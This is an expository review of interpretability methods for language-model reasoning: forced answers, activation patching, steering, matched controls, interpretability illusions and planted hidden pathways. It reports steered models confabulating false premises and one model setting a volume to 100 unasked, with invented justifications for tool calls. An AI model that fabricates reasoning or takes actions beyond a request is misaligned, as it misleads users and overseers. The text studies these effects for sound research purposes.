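The spread of the larger model's forced answers also gave some indication of where evidence was missing. The researchers sorted the test questions into thirds by this spread. After reasoning, the model correctly answered 56% of the questions with the narrowest spread and 13% of those with the widest. Reasoning changed accuracy by no more than about 4 points in any third. The correct answer appeared in the prompt for 16% of the narrow-spread questions and 5% of the wide-spread ones.

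Longer reasoning can lower accuracy on tasks that depend on judging evidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted missing confidence labels for statements about climate science. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of between 64 and 192 tokens, and fell to about 35.7% at 768 tokens.

The subject of a question doesn't really determine the gap between its forced and resampled answers. A forecast could have a large gap if it depends on counting the days between two dates, while a sum that the model has memorised would have none.

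### What the gap leaves out

To decide whether a model should stop reasoning at a given point, we need both its forced and its resampled answers from that point. Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly if the model continues, while their forced answers are right 75% and 25% of the time. Stopping improves accuracy in the first trace and lowers it in the second, but resampling alone can't distinguish them.

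Stopping early seems to offer little gain in accuracy. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tested an ideal rule that used the right answer to stop each trace at its best checkpoint. The rule raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the model has to answer. *VERS* (2026), a paper about steering reasoning models, compared ways of proceeding from the point where four consecutive forced answers agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. Across 387 questions, returning the agreed answer was 13.7 percentage points less accurate than letting the model reason further. Closing the thinking section and letting the model write out an answer was only 3.9 points less accurate. The reasoning stopped at the same place in both cases, so nearly 10 of the 13.7 points came from the restrictive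 way of answering.

Models also usually don't answer at such points unless forced to. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* closed the thinking section in 160 truncated traces without adding a suffix. In 69% of them, the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens and tended to resume reasoning instead. When it did answer, its answer matched the forced one 82% of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only the prefixes from which the model answered without a suffix.

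The gap averages over everything still to come, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The forecaster's small accuracy gain doesn't rule out a forced answer that changes several times during the reasoning and then returns to where it began. Detecting those changes would require an answer trajectory.

Comparing different traces at different lengths can also make further reasoning seem to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished traces, the accuracy of forced answers fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that continued through that stretch improved by 8.5 points, but many traces with correct answers finished and dropped out of the average, which lowered it by 16.8 points.

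The gap between forced and resampled answers also does not show whether the model relied on what it wrote. A model that can multiply 17 × 23 without writing out the steps could still write the same trace as the model in the invented example. Its forced and resampled answers would then agree at every point in the trace, whether or not it used the products it wrote down.

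## What does patching activations show?

Suppose the model writes 17 × 3 = 51 and then 340 + 51 = 391. A researcher can use activation patching to test whether the model used the 51 it had written. The researcher changes the model's activations at the 51, without altering the text, and checks whether the sum changes.

### Two runs and a swap

In the multiplication, patching a written product takes four steps:

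1. Run the model on 17 × 24, where it writes 17 × 4 = 68, and save the activations at the token "68".
2. Choose a layer, for example layer 8.
3. Run the model on 17 × 23 up to the token "51", and write the saved layer-8 activation over the one there.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it writes 408 instead of 391.

The text still contains "51", and the patch affects only the layers above layer 8, at that token and every later one. When the model processes a later token, layer 5 uses layer 4's output for "51", which the patch didn't change. Layer 9 uses layer 8's output, which now comes from "68". A patch in a late layer can therefore come too late, because later tokens may already have received the number from earlier layers. A patch in a very early layer is almost the same as replacing the token.

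### Restoring, breaking and predicting an answer

A restoring patch takes activations from a run that ends in the right answer and puts them into a run that doesn't. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tests this on 32 short maths word problems, moving activations from a run with written reasoning into a run on the same question without written reasoning. This improved the output more than the paper's other patches, including a control that used randomly generated activations.

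A breaking patch does the reverse of a restoring patch, copying activations from a run with a wrong answer into one with the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring shows whether the activations are sufficient for the answer, while breaking shows whether they are necessary, and that neither result implies the other.

The sum 340 + 51 depends on both products. If a trace has both wrong, restoring only one won't bring back 391, but in a correct trace, breaking either one is enough to lose it. Now suppose the trace states 391 twice, after the sum and again after a check, and the model could copy the answer from either place. Breaking one statement has no effect because the model can still copy the other. A researcher who used only breaking patches, one at a time, would conclude that neither statement matters. Models also have backup components that take over when others fail.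 Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Breaking an answer can mislead, because almost any serious damage to a model will do it. On a yes-or-no question, a model reduced to guessing changes its answer half the time. Restoring an answer can mislead too. Researchers often measure restoration by the difference between the right answer's logit and a wrong answer's, where a logit is the score an answer gets before the model turns its scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can narrow this difference just by damaging the model, because the damage lowers the wrong answer's score.

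In the third kind of experiment, the researcher predicts the answer the patch should produce. If the model adds the two products in its trace, replacing 51 with 68 should give 408, and an answer of 400 or 17 would count as damage. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) applies this standard to hypotheses about what a component does. A hypothesis succeeds if changing a variable in the proposed calculation has the same effect as patching the component.

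This test is the strictest of the three because random damage rarely produces one particular number out of many. It also checks what the activation contains, whereas a broken answer shows only that something in the activation matters.

Taking the 68 from a different run can make the test stricter. The run on 17 × 24 ends in 408, so a patch that carried over its final answer would also pass. If the 68 came from a run on 17 × 34, which ends in 578, an answer of 408 would be hard to explain unless the model had added the new 68 to its own 340.

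### Swapping a step the model has written

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) applies a test of the third kind to reasoning the models wrote themselves. Each prompt listed facts about invented names in the form "The r of X is Y", and answering the question required chaining two to six of them. The model wrote the name it reached at each step on a numbered line, then gave its answer. Because the names were invented, the model couldn't have learned the facts in training.

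For every step, they made a second prompt with one fact changed so that the step led to a different name. The original prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so they could predict the answer the patch should produce. They saved the activations at the different name when the model ran on the second prompt. Then they ran the original prompt, replaced the activations at the tokens where the model had stated the original name with the saved ones, and let the model continue. They counted a patch as successful only if the model gave the predicted answer.

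Qwen3-4B solved 224 of 250 problems in the required format, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only those. These are their main results for that model, with patches at layer 8:

| Intervention | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Patch where the model states the step | 76.9 |
| Same activations at a random position | 11.3 |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0 |
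| Edit the text of the step | 88.2 |

The model can't solve these problems without the facts in the prompt, so 83% is roughly how often patching works when the dependence is certain. Patches to stated steps work about 93% as often (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put this ratio at 96%). They also patched in names from other problems, which had no facts in the current prompt. The model answered with such a name in only 1–15% of cases, so it usually wasn't repeating whatever name the patch supplied.

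The success rate was 78.3% at layer 4, and the effect was gone by layer 20 of 36. This suggests that by layer 20 the later tokens had already received the name from the layers below, not that the later layers do nothing.

About a quarter of the patches were on the last step of a chain, which names the answer. For these, the model only had to copy the name to its answer line, as Garcia's models copied the last line of a solution. A successful patch on an earlier step is more informative, because the model had to look up further facts to get from the new name to the predicted answer.

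The results for Qwen3-1.7B were weaker. It solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the required format. Patching at the model's best middle layer produced the predicted answer 54.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for text edits. The success rate for patching fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, whereas the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's written steps become decorative as problems get longer. But a patch early in a six-step chain succeeds only if the model then completes up to five more lookups correctly, and this model often fails at long chains. Text edits also became less effective, producing the predicted answer less than half the time at six steps. Part of the decline could therefore come from the model's trouble finishing the altered chain.

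### Do text edits overstate dependence?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text editing and activation patching on the same reasoning steps in Qwen3-4B. The model gave the predicted answer only after the text edit for 111 steps, and only after the patch for 14. They argue that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, because the model may simply be rereading the altered text.

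But a model that rereads the text still depends on it, as it would if it looked back at "51" to get the second number for its sum.

The methods also differ less than they seem to, since editing text also affects a model only through its activations. Editing a step changes the activations at every layer at that position, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The patch may also lose part of the new name, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane cut the activations to fit when two names had different numbers of tokens. Both differences would make patching understate the dependence.

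Patching the fact in the prompt fails 17% of the time, even though the model has no other source for it. If the same share of step patches failed for technical reasons, the corrected rate would be 76.9 / 0.83, or about 93%, which is higher than the rate for text edits. This correction is crude, because a patched fact has to influence the whole trace, while a patched step has to influence only the rest of it. Still, the 11-point gap between text edits and step patches is no larger than the failure rate for patching the fact in the prompt.

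The gap was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that text edits mislead most on easy problems. However, the last step is half the steps in a two-step problem and only a sixth in a six-step one. If the model nearly always copies an edited last line, text edits will do best on short problems for that reason alone. Separate results for last steps and earlier steps would help settle this.

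Text edits might overstate the dependence in some cases, for example if an odd-looking name makes the model attend to a line it would otherwise have ignored. Moving the patch from layer 8 to layer 4 also closed only 1.4 points of the gap, so information in layers 5 to 8 explains little of it. Still, given the current evidence, it is at least as likely that patches miss some of the dependence as that text edits exaggerate it.

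### Matched controls

Any patch can disturb a model, so researchers need to know how much of the patch's effect comes from the disturbance. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) compare breaking patches with a matched control. They give a model a prompt with reasoning and replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with ones from a prompt without reasoning. For the control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, averaging over several draws.

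Let D be the fall in the log probability of a reference answer when they patch the reasoning, and let C be the average fall when they patch the control tokens. Their score at each layer is

max(0, D − C) / (D + C),

which they set to zero when both falls are tiny. If D is 0.6 and C is 0.2, the score is 0.5. If both are 0.6, it is 0, because the reasoning tokens matter no more than the others. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, since falls of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.5.

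In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches produced the predicted answer, but the model's average score was 0.0000 on 20 prompts from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used facts and reasoning steps supplied with the dataset instead of the model's own trace. A model may also know enough to answer a general-knowledge question directly, but it can't guess the end of a chain of invented names. The control tokens can also include the question. If patching the control tokens does as much damage as patching the reasoning, the score is zero even when the reasoning matters.

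Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score at one layer doesn't prove that the model bypassed the reasoning, because the model may have moved the information to other positions in earlier layers. Moving the information can't easily explain a score of zero at every layer, but the other differences might.

The choice of tokens to patch also matters. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two models descriptions of moral conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Adding the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong lowered the first model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the second's from 76.2% to 72.6%. A search of 500 responses from each model found that 113 of the first model's responses mentioned the user's opinion, compared with only 4 of the second's.

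To find where the suggestion had its effect, Im and colleagues held each response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They first trained a small module to find important positions, then tested those positions with ordinary patches. Patching the final question together with filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation removed 16.2% of the KL divergence between the two conditions in one model and 19.3% in the other. Patching the chosen positions removed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random positions.

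So part of the suggestion's influence passed through tokens that a reader would skip. The question could carry this influence because it came after the suggestion in the prompt. But over 80% of the difference remained after these patches, so most of the influence may have travelled by other routes.

### Changing a decision before the reasoning starts

Other researchers look for a decision in the activations before the model has written any reasoning, then try to change it. They use **steering**, which adds a fixed direction to the activations instead of replacing them with those from another run. To find the direction, they average the activations just before the reasoning over runs that end in "yes", do the same for runs that end in "no", and take the difference:

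v = mean(yes) − mean(no)

Steering then changes an activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five models that had no special training in reasoning on four sets of two-option questions. In one set, the models had to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On most of the sets, the activations just before the reasoning predicted the final answer well. Steering changed the answer in more than half of cases.

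As a control, they steered in random directions of the same length, at right angles to v. These flipped fewer answers, but their flip rate tended to level off at around 50%, which is what guessing would produce. A flip rate of 50% on two-option questions is therefore weak evidence unless the control rate is much lower, as it was in the two largest models.

In its written reasoning, the model sometimes invented a false premise that supported the new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In other cases it reasoned correctly and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

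Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, so the steering must have done more than damage the model. But a second look at 200 of the classified traces suggests a lot of damage. The judge model had originally labelled 47 of them as confabulation, 40 as having correct premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The sample covers a range of steering strengths, and this incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger.

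Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool. They steered 100 examples in each direction on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The table shows the percentage of decisions that the strongest steering changed.

| Model and benchmark | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
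| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so these flips don't come from disturbance alone.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its reasoning identified the same problem but still led it to set the volume to 100.

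Two judge models gave the same classification to 58 of the When2Call examples in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the model's reasoning justified the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions. When steering stopped the model from calling a tool, its reasoning showed more hedging and re-evaluation in 18 of 27 cases. Reasoning traces that switched to a tool call also grew from an average of 420 tokens to 735.

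Both studies took the direction from the model's state before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, so neither changed only that earlier state. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of their effect may come from steering the answer tokens directly.

Esakkiraja and colleagues' results suggest that steering also works through the reasoning. With thinking off, the strongest steering changed only 18% and 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call decisions, compared with 49% and 62% with thinking on. If steering only overwrote a finished decision, the reasoning shouldn't have made so much difference. Adding the steering direction only at the last token before the reasoning would better test whether the decision was already there.

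Cox and colleagues also tested the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, where steering changed few more answers than the random directions did, even on questions about anachronisms, where early activations predicted the answer well. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace. But Esakkiraja and colleagues did change reasoning models' decisions, so the task probably matters too. Models seem to settle on tool choices unusually early, since Qwen3-4B's forced answers on them hardly ever changed. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* also reports that models invent reasoning for an answer they are steered towards, and that reasoning after the fact is less common in step-by-step maths.

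### What the size of an effect means

A patch effect shows that content at a particular place in the model affects the output, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence. The 76.9% is the share of patches that produced the predicted answer. A patch may switch the answer from 391 to 408 just as completely when the model originally gave 391 a probability of 0.99 as when it gave 391 a probability of 0.55.

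A change in probability is hard to interpret without knowing the starting probability. Suppose a patch adds 2 to the logit of 408 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The probability of 408 rises to 3.6% if it started at 0.5%, and to 76% if it started at 30%. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure effects as logit differences, although these also don't measure how likely the answer is to be right.

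The effect also depends on which runs the researcher compares. A patch between 17 × 23 and 17 × 24 can find activations that represent the last digit, but it will miss those that make the model multiply, because both runs have them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of altering the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", in the older model GPT-2 XL. Adding random noise to the subject gave a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in a similar subject, possibly because the noise pushed the model into an abnormal state.

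The effects of separate patches also don't add up to the model's overall view. Replacing the 340 might change the answer every time, and so might replacing the 51, because the sum depends on both. These two effects therefore can't be shares of a single belief in 391. Neither result shows whether the model would have gone on to check its answer without the patch.

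## Can a patch create the answer it seems to find?

A patch can lead to the right answer even if the patched activation never contained it. For this reason, a result that Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) report in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* is easy to misread. They moved activations from a run with reasoning into a run without it, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with 1,319 test questions.

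For each question, they had the model reason step by step and saved its activations at every token. They then gave it the same question with an instruction to answer with only the final number. At the last token of this prompt, they replaced the activation at one layer with a saved one and let the model generate up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every token of the trace, at every other layer.

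Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the questions right when told to answer without showing steps. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one patch led to the right answer. Those questions include all but six of the roughly 200 the model had got wrong even with reasoning. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B are 19.8% and 99.7%.

The experiment falls well short of showing that Llama knew the answer to nearly every question but failed to give it.

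### The best of 2,500 tries

The 8.7% comes from one try per question, while the 99.5% counts a question as solved if any of its patches worked. Depending on the layer, a single patch worked 18–33% of the time in Llama and 24–35% in Qwen.

There were many patches per question. In a later control, 100 questions supplied about 65,000 successful patches, or about 650 per question. If about a quarter of all patches work, there were roughly 2,500 tries per question.

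If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 2,500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8.7% | 8.7% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |

If each try has an independent 18% chance of success, 27 tries give a 99.5% chance of at least one success. With enough tries, even a patch that works once in a thousand would "recover" most of the answers.

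The tries aren't independent, because all the patches for one question share its difficulty, and neighbouring tokens and layers have similar activations. Successes therefore cluster. In the most extreme case, every patch would work on a quarter of the questions and none would work on the rest, so 2,500 tries would do no better than one. The 99.5% figure rules out clustering that strong. Almost every question has some patch that works, but that doesn't mean the answer is easy to find in the model's activations. When the original trace ended in a wrong answer, the median share of patches that worked was 8%.

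A fairer comparison would give the unpatched model as many tries, by randomly sampling thousands of direct answers to each question and checking whether any is right.

### Patches that restart the reasoning

Many of the successful patches made the model ignore the instruction to show no steps. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs by type:

| What the model wrote after the patch | Right answer per patch (%) | Questions with at least one success (%) |
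|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5 | 99.0 |
| Mostly equations | 51.8 | 97.0 |
| One short step | 36.6 | 94.2 |
| Only a final answer | 10.8 | 92.7 |

These rates, combined with how often each type occurred, imply that about five in six successful patches produced some written working. When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 8.7% without a patch. Those patches still "recovered" 92.7% of the questions, which shows how much counting the best of many attempts inflates a low success rate.

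Patches from verbs worked 42% of the time, compared with 19% for patches from the results of calculations. If the activations held the answer, patches from the numbers in the trace should have worked best. Verbs were also the tokens that most often set off full reasoning.

In one example, the problem is to work out how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. The original trace didn't account for there being three cats and gave an answer of six days. The successful patch came from the word "need", about 13 tokens into that trace, which is too early for the model to have calculated much. The patched model began with "need to find out how many days", worked through the problem again, and correctly answered two.

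Patching a single location early in the trace, the same one for every question, recovered 80% of the questions when the model had enough room to write. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning gets 84.6%. The effect is real and doesn't depend on thousands of tries per question, but it looks like the effect of letting the model reason.

Some successes may be luck. One question asks what James spends on birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, and the answer is $12. After one patch the model wrote only "12", which counts as recovering the answer but could also be the older son's age, copied from the question.

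To check whether the activations' content mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations behind those 65,000 successful patches with random vectors of the same length. The model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time. They reasonably attribute the rest of the effect to the original activations' content, but that content could be something like "start explaining" rather than the answer. Patching in activations from a trace on a different question would help distinguish these two possibilities.

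They also used random vectors only where a patch had already worked, because elsewhere the vectors might succeed by chance and inflate the figure. But such chance successes count towards the 99.5%. At a success rate of 20.7%, about 135 random vectors succeeded per question on average. Unless these successes were concentrated on a few easy questions, random vectors alone would "recover" a large share of the 100.

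Other fields have made this mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that appeared to respond. The paper reports similar false findings from a language model with random weights, and recommends running the entire analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism being tested for. For patching, that means repeating the whole search with control vectors and comparing the best rate from each search.

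### Activations the model never produces by itself

A patch that works reliably at one fixed location can still mislead, because the patched model may be in a state that no ordinary text would put it in. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how this can happen in a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Each input is a list of four numbers:

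- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

One of the network's units adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two. It outputs the result if the result is positive, and zero otherwise. The result is zero or less for all four inputs, so the unit outputs zero for each of them.

The average of the class A inputs minus the average of the class B inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network answers A, as a researcher looking for the "class A direction" would hope, but the answer comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in how the network normally recognises class A. Steering experiments on reasoning models add the same kind of average difference, so they could also produce an answer through units that the model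 doesn't normally use to reach it.

Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods all pushed activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the directions of the shift. It matters when it activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. A shift that has no visible effect in one context can also change the answer in another.

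An obvious check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this check by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Disabling them showed which successes had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a patch's success was genuine or used a planted pathway. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The successes that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

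Liu and Chen propose looking at later layers instead. They record the range of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, rerun the patched model with every neuron held within its range, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It scored 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range but their combination was unusual. A refined version did better on most tasks.

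In models without planted pathways, the test flagged none of the successful full-activation patches. This suggests that few, if any, involved neurons leaving their range, since the same threshold caught 80–94% of such cases when they were planted. But it caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases where neurons stayed in range, so those cases could be common and go undetected.

The tasks also involved short sentences and one-word answers, with patches between closely matched prompts. Mehrafarin and colleagues made a much bigger change by moving an activation from the middle of a worked solution to the end of a prompt that asks for no working. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a patch's measured effect includes interactions with other components, and that these grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. A patch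 from 17 × 24 into 17 × 23 is therefore easier to interpret.

### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Some researchers patch only one direction within an activation. A method called distributed alignment search trains this direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along the trained direction can have that effect even if the model never uses the direction.

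Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x from its input to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also varies with x, but it has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 51 and we patch from a run with 68, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 17 between the runs. The patch spreads that difference over both units, adding 8.5 to each, so the hidden units become (59.5, 8.5, 51). The output is then 2 × 8.5 + 51 = 68.

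The patch therefore has exactly the effect of replacing 51 with 68, although the unit that carries the number still holds 51. Information about the difference between the runs came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish sentences that name two people and then describe one of them giving something to the other. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and John is the one handing over some milk, the right last word is "Mary". They trained one direction inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and another in the main activation vector that every layer adds to. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. If a patch removed more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

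| What they patched | In the MLP (%) | In the main vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Everything at that location | −8 | 123.6 |

The last two rows are the available checks. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP doesn't push the model towards the wrong name at all. The direction in the main vector passes both checks.

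Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions in most MLP layers that lie between two components passing information to each other, and they were able to produce one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They interpret the result as a failure to find anything, because patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that because several components usually share a task, removing nearly half of the logit difference by patching one is substantial.

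Wu and colleagues also show that the check can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the number. They take that unit's direction, remove the part that doesn't affect the output, and patch along the rest. This moves the output only from 51 to 54.4, a fifth of the way to 68.

This objection is weaker than it looks. By the same calculation, the illusory direction reaches 57.8. If we rescale what remains to full length, the two directions become identical and both give 68. This network's output depends on only one combination of its units, so the check can't separate a genuine direction from an illusory one. In GPT-2, however, whose MLP has 768 outputs, the check gave clearly different results for the two locations.

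The three-unit example proves that the illusion is possible, but researchers haven't settled how common it is. Liu and Chen found that training a direction makes the problem worse. On the he-or-she task, they trained directions on models with planted pathways. When those pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of the directions' successes ran mainly through the pathways. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%.

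In unmodified models, Liu and Chen mostly found no successes that depended on out-of-range activity. They trained directions that had to avoid the main ones the model uses, and none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B depended on such activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task did. They describe these 49 as candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism there.

Patches that replace a whole activation in the main vector, like those of Mehrafarin and colleagues, are much less prone to this illusion. The risk is greater when researchers train a direction to represent "the model's current answer".

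### Backups that hide a real dependence

Patches can also miss a dependence that exists, because later components may make up for a component that a researcher removes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For many heads in Pythia-1B and other models, later components made up for part of the loss, but removing a head usually still had a small effect.

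Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a model can appear to compensate for an ablation without anything switching on. Suppose an activation adds 4 to the logit of 391, and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the activation adds, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the activation also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. The neuron appears to compensate because it no longer subtracts anything.

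If the small effect comes from a standing counterweight, a fall of 2 accurately measures the activation's overall contribution. But a true backup is idle until something fails, so the model might rely on an activation for the full 4 and lose only 1 without it.

We can tell these cases apart by changing the activation gradually. A counterweight responds in proportion to the change, whereas a backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models judging whether statements were true. They weakened and then reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgement, and measured how 81 later directions responded. Of the 81 responses, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those came from counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well.

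The study covers one task and one answer token, and the researchers chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false". It doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere, especially in a long trace where the model can write a lost number down again.

Redundant copies, such as an answer that appears twice in the trace, cause a similar problem even without compensation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the effect of patching a new answer into one copy does not limit the effect of removing that copy, or vice versa. Researchers can check for redundancy by removing the suspected copies together.

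Backups also complicate the test for hidden pathways. The test holds later neurons within their range, which is itself an intervention, and Liu and Chen note that other components may compensate for it.

### Controls for a claim about belief

Suppose a model has just written a plan to split 17 × 23, and we want to know whether it already held 391 at the end of the plan. Moving an activation from that point into a run that answers the same question directly can't show this, because the model could compute 391 from the question during that run.

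The activation should come from a different problem, such as 17 × 24, and the patched model should answer 408 immediately, with no room for written working. Even then, the activation may have supplied only the 24, and the model may have done the multiplication as it answered. Forced answers raise the same difficulty, and avoiding it requires problems that the model can't solve without writing out steps.

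The researcher should choose the token and layer on one set of problems and report the success rate on another. That rate should be well above the rates for random vectors and for activations from the same token and layer in unrelated problems. If the method searches over many patches or uses a trained direction, the controls should get the same search.

A successful patch should still work when later neurons are held within their natural range. A single failed patch isn't enough to show that the model did *not* hold or use an answer. To show that, the researcher would have to remove the likely copies of the answer together and vary the strength of the change.

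Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches on chains of invented names meet several of these conditions. But the steps they patched were already in the text, so their experiment can't show that the model held an answer before writing it.

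## How do these readings compare with a probe that leaves the run untouched?

A probe only reads the activations of an ordinary run, so it can't create an answer in the model. Its results can still mislead, because they depend on which activations the researcher chooses and what the researcher trains the probe to predict.

### One token or many

The simplest kind of probe reads a single activation h, from one layer and one token. A linear probe gives each possible answer a the score

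wₐ · h + bₐ

and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts wₐ and bₐ until the probabilities fit the known answers of many traces.

Suppose the multiplication is a multiple-choice question in which 391 is option C. At the equals sign in "17 × 3 =", the activation has to help produce 51. Even if the model has already settled on C, it doesn't need C to write the next number or comma, so many activations along the way may show no sign of it.

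An attention probe reads every token so far and learns which ones to rely on. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average of the activations,

z = Σ λₛ hₛ, where λₛ = exp(q · hₛ) / Σ exp(q · hᵤ),

and applies the linear probe to z instead of h. Both sums run over all tokens up to the current one, and q is another vector learned in training. Tokens whose activations point in the direction of q get the most weight.

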